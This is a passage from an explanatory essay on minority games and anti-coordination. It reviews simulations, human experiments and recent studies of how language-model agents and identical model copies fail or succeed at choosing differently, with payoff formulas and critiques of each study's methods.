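| 101 to 0 | ±101 | 101 |
| 76 to 25 | ±51 | 26 |
| Coin flips, typically about 56 to 45 | Varies | 1 |
| 51 to 50 | ±1 | 0.01 |

Volatility depends on how much players act alike. If each player chooses both sides equally often and the average correlation between two players' choices is ρ, the volatility is

1 + (N − 1)ρ.

With 101 players, a correlation of only 0.01 between any two players doubles the volatility, and a correlation of about −0.01 is enough for an almost perfect split. In a large crowd, a similarity too slight to notice between any two players can make the outcome much more volatile.

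Challet and Zhang also tried giving winners more points when the minority was smaller. Each of x winners received about N/x − 2 points. Minorities became smaller than before, so the stronger reward for rarity made the split less even.

### When a crowd beats coin flips

Challet and Zhang found that with 1,001 players, the swings shrank as the memory m rose from 6 to 8 to 10 rounds. Savit, Manuca and Riolo then found in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses* that when each player has two tables, the volatility depends almost entirely on 2^m/N, the number of possible histories divided by the number of players.

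| 2^m/N | Example with 101 players | Volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Far below one third | m = 2 | Above 1, so worse than coin flips |
| Around one half | m = 6 | At its lowest, and better than coin flips |
| Very large | m = 12 | Close to 1 |

Short memories do badly because too many players react to the same result in the same way. When a particular history first comes up, no table has a record for it, and the players split about evenly. Suppose A wins. Every table that lists A for that history gains a point, and when the history comes up again, players who have such a table tend to use it. Only about a quarter of players hold two tables that both list B, so the other three quarters choose A and lose. The tables that list B now gain a point, the scores are level again, and the cycle restarts.

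A longer memory means more histories, so a point earned on one of them matters less to a table's total score. *The Minority Game*, by Moro, explains the improvement in terms of crowds and "anti-crowds". Players whose best tables are similar move together as a crowd. When 2^m/N is around one half, there is often an anti-crowd whose best tables give the opposite choices, and the two groups largely cancel out. When the ratio is very large, hardly any two players have similar tables, so they act almost independently and do about as well as players who choose at random.

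Moro describes simulations in which Andrea Cavagna replaced the real history with random numbers that every player could see, and the volatility stayed the same. This is evidence against the idea that a longer memory helps because players understand the past better. The players need a shared signal to which they respond in different ways. Their responses come from the random distribution of tables and were not designed to fit together, as a traffic light's instructions are.

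Challet and Zhang showed what happens when those differences disappear by replacing the worst player with a copy of the best one at regular intervals. The swings became smaller over time when one of the copy's tables was replaced at random. With exact copies, the population filled up with clones of a single successful player. Challet and Zhang report "tremendous waste" in this case, since a winning set of tables stops winning when everybody has it.

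### People in groups of five

Human players do somewhat better than they would by flipping coins. *Competition and Coordination in Experimental Minority Games* (Devetag, 2007) reports an experiment in which fixed groups of five people played 100 rounds and everyone on the smaller side received the same payment. At most two people can win each round. If all five flipped coins, which is the mixed equilibrium, an average of 1.56 would win.

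In an earlier paper, *Coordination and self-organization in minority games*, Bottazzi and Devetag (2002) reported that the groups were more efficient on average than this benchmark in every version of the experiment. Showing players the full distribution of the others' choices didn't significantly improve efficiency. A substantial share of players were "inertial", tending to repeat their choices.

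Inertia may partly explain why the groups did well. If two people always choose A and two always choose B, two people win every round whatever the fifth does. The fifth person always loses, because whichever side they join becomes the majority, so they can't do better by switching.

### Language models at the bar

A population of language-model agents can resemble Challet and Zhang's clones, because a single model can control every agent. But the results depend heavily on whether agents can see the crowd before they act.

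In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed 20 agents running OpenAI's GPT-4o on a grid with a bar in the middle. The agents moved one step at a time and could talk to others nearby. Those inside the bar learned whether it was comfortable, and it stopped being comfortable once 12 agents were there. The prompt gave the agents no goal or points.

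In ten runs, the number of agents in the bar rose to 12 and tended to settle slightly above it. Agents inside chose to stay 76.5% of the time when the bar was comfortable and 42.4% when it was crowded, and those who had been inside longer were more likely to stay. Takata and colleagues compare this tolerance of crowding to people settling for a good enough evening. The agents had an easier task than Arthur's customers because they could see that the bar was full and leave.

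In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), groups of three or four agents repeatedly and simultaneously decided whether to request a unit of a limited resource, without communicating. An agent scored +1 for requesting a unit when total requests were within capacity or for not requesting one when they exceeded it, and −1 otherwise. With four agents and a capacity of two, groups of larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 exceeded capacity in 72.5% of rounds, compared with 53.8% for smaller models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku. Four agents flipping coins would exceed it in 31.25% of rounds.

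Mori and Johnson suggest that more capable models reason more alike and therefore overload the resource more often. However, coin flipping isn't what the scoring encourages. Suppose three agents might go and the fourth is deciding. Going wins if at most one of the others goes, and staying away wins only if all three do. If p is each agent's probability of going, the two choices are equally good when

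(1 − p)²(1 + 2p) = p³,

which gives p of about 0.65. Four independent agents at this mixed equilibrium would exceed capacity in 57% of rounds, slightly more often than the smaller models did. Mori and Johnson chose their benchmark because they care about preventing overload, but the agents' instructions were to maximize their score.

The larger models' 72.5% is well above the equilibrium rate, but it doesn't show that their choices were correlated. Four independent agents who each went 74% of the time would produce the same figure. Mori and Johnson also gave the agents personalities, such as "optimist" or "contrarian", and acknowledge that these and other settings differed between the runs with larger and smaller models. With three agents and a capacity of one, all-optimist groups exceeded capacity in 89% of rounds and all-cautious groups in 25%. Groups of contrarians, told to do the opposite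 of what most others would do, still exceeded it in 70%.

Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, tested whether agents do better when they see more of each other's past choices. Ten copies of a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, played a version of El Farol for 20 rounds. An agent that went to the bar scored 10 if fewer than seven went and −2 otherwise, while an agent that stayed home scored 1. The group's total score, with later rounds weighted slightly less, averaged 192 when agents saw only the previous attendance and their own record. It averaged 125 when each agent also saw every other agent's past choices.

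If everyone had stayed home, the total would have been 128, which is also the expected total at the mixed equilibrium, where going must yield an average of 1. So the fully informed agents gained almost nothing from having a bar, while a group that sent six agents every round would have scored about 820. Ilami and Heydari found that agents tended to avoid what they had seen others do. That is sensible for one agent, but when all ten react to the same information in the same way, they all stay away and then all go. This is another case of Arthur's self-defeating forecast, although the evidence comes from one small model in one game of this type.

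### A stronger model among weaker ones

In a mixed crowd, a better player can profit from the others' habits. Challet and Zhang put players with memories of 1 to 10 rounds into the same minority game and found that those with longer memories won more often, up to a memory of about six rounds. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) ask how long this advantage lasts as more players gain it.

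Their benchmark starts from a crowd of weaker agents that leans slightly toward one side after any given history. Each weaker agent chooses that side with probability 1/2 + ε. Each stronger agent recognizes the lean and chooses the opposite side with probability q. On average, a weaker agent adds 2ε votes to the favored side, and a stronger agent adds 2q − 1 votes to the other. If a share f of the agents are strong, the two pulls balance when

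(1 − f) × 2ε = f × (2q − 1),

so the critical share is

f* = 2ε/(2ε + 2q − 1).

Below f*, the side that the weaker agents favor is the majority, and the stronger agents win by opposing it. Above f*, enough stronger agents choose the other side to make it the majority. In a very large population, a stronger agent's advantage over a weaker one therefore drops at f* from 2q − 1 + 2ε to −(2q − 1 + 2ε). A higher q lowers f*, because fewer stronger agents are needed to reverse the advantage when each opposes the weaker agents' side more reliably.

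This assumes that the stronger agents all keep following the same rule, which Chong and colleagues call herding. They contrast it with sharing, in which the stronger agents divide themselves between the two sides as well as possible, so some of them have to take the losing side in each round for the others to win. Under sharing, the advantage above f* in a large population would shrink to 2ε/f but stay positive. It would no longer depend on q, because room on the winning side is limited and a better model can't create more.

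Each of the 11 agents in the pilot experiment saw the winning sides of the last three rounds and its own choices and payoffs. The stronger agents ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the weaker ones Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A win scored +1 and a loss −1. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and Chong and colleagues analyzed the last 50. They estimated ε as 0.039 from runs with only weaker agents and q as 0.737 from runs with a single stronger agent. With these values, the formula gives an f* of 0.078/(0.078 + 0.474), or 0.14, which is about one and a half agents out of 11.

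| Stronger agents | Measured advantage per round | Predicted if they herd | Predicted if they share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 2 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 |
| 3 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 |
| 6 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 |

The measured threshold of 0.13 was close to the herding prediction of 0.14, but this agreement is partly luck. With so few runs, the prediction has a 95% range of 0.07 to 0.25. Chong and colleagues also count the advantage as gone once it falls to 0.05. If they had used zero instead, the measured threshold would have been 0.17.

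The reversal at six agents is the most convincing result, because the two predictions have opposite signs there. The advantage of a single stronger agent is much less certain. That agent still lost an average of 0.13 per round, while the weaker ones lost 0.25, and the standard error of 0.13 is larger than the difference. The stronger agent also had little to exploit, because the weaker agents behaved almost like coin flippers. Eleven coin flippers would also lose about 0.25 each per round, since the majority always outnumbers the minority.

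The stronger model also may not have been responding to the crowd at all. The estimate of q measures how predictable its choices were after a given history, not whether they opposed the crowd's lean. They opposed it only 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the model ignored the crowd. Resembling each other is enough to make the stronger agents lose. Six agents that shared a rule unrelated to the crowd would do almost as badly, with a predicted advantage of −0.28, because six of 11 form a majority whenever they agree.

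In the mixed groups, the correlation between two stronger agents' choices was between 0.22 and 0.25, while for weaker agents it was close to zero. When all 11 agents ran the stronger model, the correlation was 0.16 and the volatility was 2.59, close to the 2.6 given by the formula 1 + 10 × 0.16. Each agent lost 0.40 per round. With a memory of three rounds, 2^m/N is 8/11 (about 0.73), which is in the range where Savit and colleagues' simulated players did better than random choice. But those players had different tables, and a favorable ratio doesn't help agents who all respond to the same history in a similar way.

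Chong and colleagues tested one pair of models using one prompt, with only one to three runs per setting. They did not test groups with four or five stronger agents, so the reversal could begin anywhere between three and six. The two models also differ in more than ability. Testing six identical agents running a third model of middling ability would help show how much of the loss comes from the agents being alike.

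### How much randomness a group of copies needs

Stronger agents could avoid spoiling their own advantage by sometimes ignoring their conclusion and flipping a coin. If each does so with probability r, its average pull falls from 2q − 1 to (1 − r)(2q − 1). The group stays small enough in effect to win if r is greater than

1 − 2ε(1 − f)/((2q − 1)f).

This rate rises with the share of stronger agents, because a larger group has to pull less strongly per member. The formula is for large populations, but with the pilot's estimates it gives a rough idea of the rates for 11 agents:

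| Stronger agents | How often each must flip a coin |
|---|---|
| 1 | Never |
| 2 | 26% of the time |
| 3 | 56% |
| 6 | 86% |
| 10 | 98% |

Flipping a coin at a fixed rate only partly solves the problem. If every stronger agent did so half of the time, the critical share would rise from 14% to 25%. Above that share they would still lose, though by less. A lone stronger agent would give up half of its expected winnings for no benefit. Ten stronger agents could avoid losing only by ignoring their model almost completely, so they would gain almost nothing from having it.

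To test private randomness, Chong and colleagues added a random number between 0 and 1 to each agent's prompt that no other agent could see. Agents could use it however they liked. With two stronger agents, the correlation between them fell from 0.24 to 0.01. It hardly changed with three, and fell from 0.25 to 0.09 with six.

The advantage did not return. It was −0.04 with two stronger agents, +0.03 with three and −0.24 with six, though the figure for six comes from a single run. For a lone stronger agent, which had no need to randomize, the advantage fell from +0.11 to −0.04.

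Few agents seem to have used the number to randomize their choices. The stronger agents' choices matched the obvious rule, "choose A if the number is below one half", in 58% of cases, compared with 50% by chance, which suggests they followed it about one time in six. The weaker agents mentioned the number in 88% of their explanations but matched the rule only 52% of the time. Even so, a group of only weaker agents coordinated better, and its volatility fell from 1.00 to 0.67. Coin flips can't explain a value below 1, and Chong and colleagues don't identify the cause. Giving every agent a number also changed the crowd that the stronger agents were playing against.

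The program that runs the agents could randomize their choices for them. In some runs, Mori and Johnson had software reverse an agent's final choice 15% of the time. They found that this kept choices more varied than raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random but may leave its decision unchanged. Reversing 15% of choices weakens an agent's average pull as much as replacing 30% of them with coin flips. By the formula above, that would be enough for two stronger agents in the pilot but not for three.

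## Copies of one language model asked to differ

Suppose we replace the two friends who had to bring bread and cheese to a picnic with two copies of one computer program, which have to choose without communicating. If the program is deterministic and both copies get the same input, they will always bring the same thing, however good the program is. If one copy predicts that the other will bring bread and switches to cheese, the other makes the same prediction and the same switch.

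Identical processors without names can't take on different roles deterministically. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) traces this result to a 1980 proof by Dana Angluin. It has become a practical problem because many systems now run several copies of one language model side by side.

### What randomness can guarantee

Copies can do better by choosing at random. With n options, a player who picks each with probability 1/n will differ from the partner with probability

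(n − 1)/n,

whatever the partner does, because any option the partner picks has only a 1/n chance of being the player's own. That is 50% for bread and cheese, 92% for the twelve months and 96% for the letters of the alphabet. No strategy guarantees more, since the partner might also be choosing evenly at random.

For two copies with the same input, this figure is also the most they can achieve. If each independently picks option i with probability pᵢ, they match with probability

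p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²,

which is smallest when all the probabilities are equal, and is then 1/n. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, give the limit for larger groups. The chance that N copies all pick different options out of K is at most

(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K).

If three copies of a model have the same input and choose independently, they can divide three tasks among themselves with a probability of at most 2/9, whatever the model, prompt or temperature.

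To reliably choose different options, the copies need something that differs between them. Patil and colleagues trained agents that each drew a random number and could see the others' numbers, so the ranking gave each agent a role. In a game with two options, this raised success from about 50% to 100%. The random numbers in the minority-game pilot were private, so they couldn't assign roles this way. *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (2026) points out that when copies privately draw random names, some may draw the same one, and they still have to find out that this happened.

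### Naming a city that the other copy won't name

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) report the largest comparison of people and language models on this problem. They asked 301 people and 16 models twelve open-ended questions, such as "name any city in the world" or "name any color". One group of people only had to give a valid answer. A second group could earn a dollar for giving the same answer as a randomly chosen partner, and a third for giving a different one. The models got equivalent instructions, with an unspecified "reward" in place of the dollar, and answered each question 50 times per condition.

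| Condition | Two people match | Two copies of one model match | Two different models match |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for matching or differing | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The copies responded to the incentive, matching less than half as often when they were rewarded for differing as when neither matching nor differing was rewarded. But even without the incentive they matched much more often than people did, and with it they still matched almost seven times as often.

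The task should have been easy, because most of the questions have many valid answers. If two copies picked uniformly at random from the 26 letters, the 12 months and, for each of the other ten questions, a shared list of 100 answers, they would give the same answer only about 2% of the time.

Ballestero and colleagues also examined the reasoning the models wrote before answering. When the models were rewarded for differing, most of this reasoning was about finding an obscure answer. That is a sensible way to avoid matching a stranger who names Paris, but a copy that reasons the same way may well choose the same obscure city.

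Match rates varied widely between models. Copies of Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer 93% of the time when they were rewarded for differing, and averaged fewer than two distinct answers in 50 attempts at each question. The five models with the lowest match rates, from 11% to 14%, all reason at length before answering, and include DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their rates were still well above the human rate.

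All of these answers date from November 2025. The models, which also included GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, are now several generations old, so the percentages may not describe current models.

### Ways to separate the copies

Ballestero and colleagues tried several ways to make the copies differ more often. Raising the temperature to the highest setting reduced matching, but people still did better. The higher temperature also reduced matching when matching was rewarded, so a user needs to know which kind of task the model will face before raising it.

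The copies behaved more like people when given personas based on the age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education of people in the experiment, but a significant gap remained. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made it write more about randomizing, but matching fell by only two percentage points.

Pairing different models worked much better, cutting the match rate from 27% to 8%. Having each copy list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random was also effective, with the copies matching 12% of the time. They produced long lists easily, so they weren't short of answers. But 12% is far above what picking evenly from the lists would give, which suggests that the models kept favoring certain items. Ordinary software could make the random pick instead.

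The rate fell to 4%, the same as for people, when one copy picked from a list and the other tried to give a different answer. The two copies now had different instructions, so they were no longer identical players.

### Doing better than the mixed equilibrium

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) tested models with formal games instead of open-ended questions. Two copies of a model played each game once, without communicating, and the prompt told each copy that its partner was the same model. The 13 models tested were two frontier models (Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna) and 11 smaller open ones.

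The score for each game was 0 if the copies' combined payoff equaled that of the worst equilibrium in which both use the same strategy, 1 if it was the highest possible, and −1 if it was the lowest possible. In the picnic game, two copies that differ half the time would score 0, and two that always differ would score 1.

Several small models did very badly in anti-coordination games. Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 12B all scored below −0.5, which in the picnic game would mean that copies brought the same thing more than three quarters of the time. The two frontier models beat the equilibrium benchmark in nearly all games. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in anti-coordination, which would mean that its copies brought different things to the picnic at least 93% of the time.

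In chicken, the small models' scores ranged from −0.21 to 0.76, with most near zero. Gemma 3 12B scored the highest of these, which is odd because it was among the worst at anti-coordination. The frontier models again did well.

The difference between the games may explain this. In chicken, as in the snow-drift game, two players can beat the mixed equilibrium by making the same choice. No outcome gives the two drivers a higher total payoff than when both shovel, so two copies that always shovel would get a perfect score without differing. If Gemma 3 12B's copies tended to choose the same action, and chose the cautious one in chicken, they would do well in chicken and badly in anti-coordination. Sinishaw and colleagues don't report the individual choices needed to confirm this.

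In pure anti-coordination, making the same choice never helps. Copies with the same input can't beat the mixed equilibrium on average, because the best they can do is choose at random, and players in the mixed equilibrium already do that. A score of 0.86 therefore means the two copies' inputs differed in some way.

The most likely explanation for how the copies differed is that each had a player number. Sinishaw and colleagues write that they queried the two copies "as Players 1 and 2". If each prompt included that number, a rule such as "Player 1 takes the first option and Player 2 the second" would let the copies differ every time. But they also write in their discussion that the copies had no player index to break the tie, which is hard to reconcile with the frontier models' scores. Running the games again without any numbers would settle the question. Until then, the result is better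 evidence that frontier models can use a label to differ than that identical players can differ without one.

### When a label is enough

Yuan and colleagues tested labels directly. Two copies of Qwen3.5-35B, a fairly small open model, had ten steps to collect eight targets. In the version that rewarded differing, the copies wasted a step if they chose the same target. The prompts differed only in the line describing the copy's role.

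| How the prompt described the two copies | Tasks completed at temperature 0 | Tasks completed at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| In the same words | 0.7% | 11.3% |
| As "A0" and "A1" | 92.7% | 99.3% |
| As leader and follower | 100% | 99.3% |

With labels as uninformative as "A0", copies that had almost always failed almost always succeeded, while the higher temperature alone helped little. But the labeled copies were also instructed to judge whether to share or divide the targets, work out a division for the whole team and take the part that matched their own label. With an ordinary prompt at temperature 0, copies labeled leader and follower completed no tasks. Those labels didn't determine which targets belonged to which copy, so both copies chose the most obvious one.

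Asking the copies to predict each other was less reliable. Their predictions were right more than 90% of the time when they had to choose the same target, but about 30% of the time when they had to choose different ones, because a copy that acts on its prediction makes the other copy's prediction wrong.

Listing the targets in a different order for each copy helped the copies choose different targets. With an ordinary prompt at a temperature of 0.7, they completed 41% of tasks when both saw the same order and 95% when one saw the reverse order. Each tended to start at the top of its own list. When the task was to choose the same target, reversing one list cut success from 97% to zero.

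Another approach is to ask a question on which the copies have to agree instead of differ. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026), when simulated robots competed for a destination, each robot's copy of the model had to name the robot that should get it. In one example, the first robot is 3 steps from the contested destination and 5 from its alternative, while the second is 4 steps from the contested destination and 8 from its alternative. Both robots arrive within 5 steps if the second gets the contested destination, but the second needs 8 steps if the first gets it.

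Five of the seven models agreed on the first attempt in more than 90% of conflicts, and Gemma 4 12B did so in 99%. Copies tend to reason alike, which helps here. The method still needs names for the robots. It also benefits from their different distances, which often make one assignment better than the other, so two robots with equal distances would be a harder test.

Newer models can also write programs that work with unfamiliar partners. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 wrote programs to play a cooperative cooking game. On one kitchen layout, programs trained by an older method scored 154 with the partner they had trained with but −55 with a partner from a separate training run. GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 138 and 137 in the same two kinds of pairing. Some of the programs took on complementary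 roles or formed conventions with a new partner during the game.

Chirra and colleagues contrast this with a study from earlier in 2026, which found that models such as GPT-5.2 coordinated poorly even in simple tasks. The models in their own study could also test and revise their programs, so the improvement may not come entirely from better models. The cooking game gives the two players distinct positions and many steps in which to adjust, while two copies making a single choice have neither. Nobody appears to have asked these newer models Ballestero and colleagues' twelve questions.

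### Advice in a snow-drift game

In the snow-drift game itself, the danger is that all the copies decide it is safe to leave the work to someone else. In *Exploit or conform?*, Klingborg, Cimpeanu and Stewart (2026) asked three open models to advise a user facing this game with b = 3 and c = 1.5. These payoffs are three quarters of the original drivers', so the mixed equilibrium is again two thirds cooperation. The prompt used neutral names for the actions and included the percentage of the user's community who believed that cooperating was good.

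As that percentage rose, the models recommended cooperation less often, with a collapse at around 67%. A selfish player would switch to defecting at this point, if the percentage is read as the chance that the partner will cooperate.

The advice is reasonable for one user but bad for two users who ask copies of the same model. If both copies read that 75% of the community favors cooperation and both recommend defecting, both users get nothing, whereas they would average 2 each at the mixed equilibrium. El Farol's customers had the same problem when they all used one forecast. Klingborg and colleagues measured how often the models recommended each action but not what pairs of users would earn, so the loss to both users is an implication of their result.

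Another version of the prompt said that the user also cared about conforming to the community and acting consistently with their own stated beliefs. This reversed the trend, and cooperation generally rose with the community's support for it. Two users who both cooperate earn 2.25 each, so encouraging conformity can help copies in the snow-drift game, at least in a community that favors cooperation, but it would lead to very bad results in the picnic example.

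### Paying for answers that nobody else gives

People who use language models to write, design or advertise often compete with others who use the same model. In *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, Raghavan (2024) asks whether competition will make their work more varied. Raghavan's model is based on Scattergories, a word game in which players might have to name a fish beginning with S. A correct answer scores only if nobody else gives it.

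Raghavan assumes that users of the same tool can make its answers more or less varied, for example by changing the temperature, but can't change which answers it ranks highest. Suppose two players use one tool and there are two possible answers, worth 3 and 2. Let p be the probability that each player gives the first. If players who give the same answer split its value, the first answer earns an average of 3(1 − p/2) and the second earns 1 + p. These are equal when p = 4/5.

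If a duplicated answer earns nothing, as in Scattergories, the first answer earns 3(1 − p) and the second earns 2p. These are equal when p = 3/5, so the stricter rule produces more variety.

It is also better for the audience, if what matters to them is the total value of the distinct answers that somebody gives.

| What the two players do | Average value to the audience | Average earnings per player |
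|---|---|---|
| Both always give the first answer, and split its value | 3 | 1.5 |
| Equilibrium when duplicates split the value | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Equilibrium when duplicates earn nothing | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Each gives a different answer | 5 | 2.5 |

If both players use the same p, no value of p gives the audience more than 3.8. Raghavan proves that whenever duplicates earn nothing, the equilibrium is the best outcome for the audience that players can reach with a common strategy. Under the model's milder rules, the equilibrium has too little variety, but the best possible outcome is worth at most twice as much. Adding players or penalizing duplicates more harshly makes the equilibrium more varied.

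The players are worse off under the strict rule because they earn nothing when they give the same answer, though the audience still gets that answer. Even under the strict rule, the audience gets well short of the 5 it would get if something told each player which answer to give.

Like Mann and Helbing's minority rewards, the rule gives credit only for answers that are both correct and uncommon. A bonus for difference alone would also reward wrong answers, such as naming "sandal" as a fish. Someone has to check the answers, which is much easier for a word game than for a forecast.

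Raghavan tested the theory by having six small language models play Scattergories at different temperatures, with a seventh model judging the answers. For a player with no competitors, Llama 3.1 was the best choice, giving a valid answer 92% of the time, against 68% for Phi-3.5. With enough competitors, Phi-3.5 did better than Llama 3.1. At higher temperatures, Phi-3.5 produced many different correct answers, while much of Llama 3.1's extra variety was wrong answers.

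These models date from 2024, so the ranking is of little use now, but the reversal still matters when choosing a model. Llama 3.1 would have ranked first in a test that gave each model one attempt at each question. Rewording the prompt changed a model's preferred answers much less than switching models did, so a player whose rivals all use the best model may do better with a slightly worse one.
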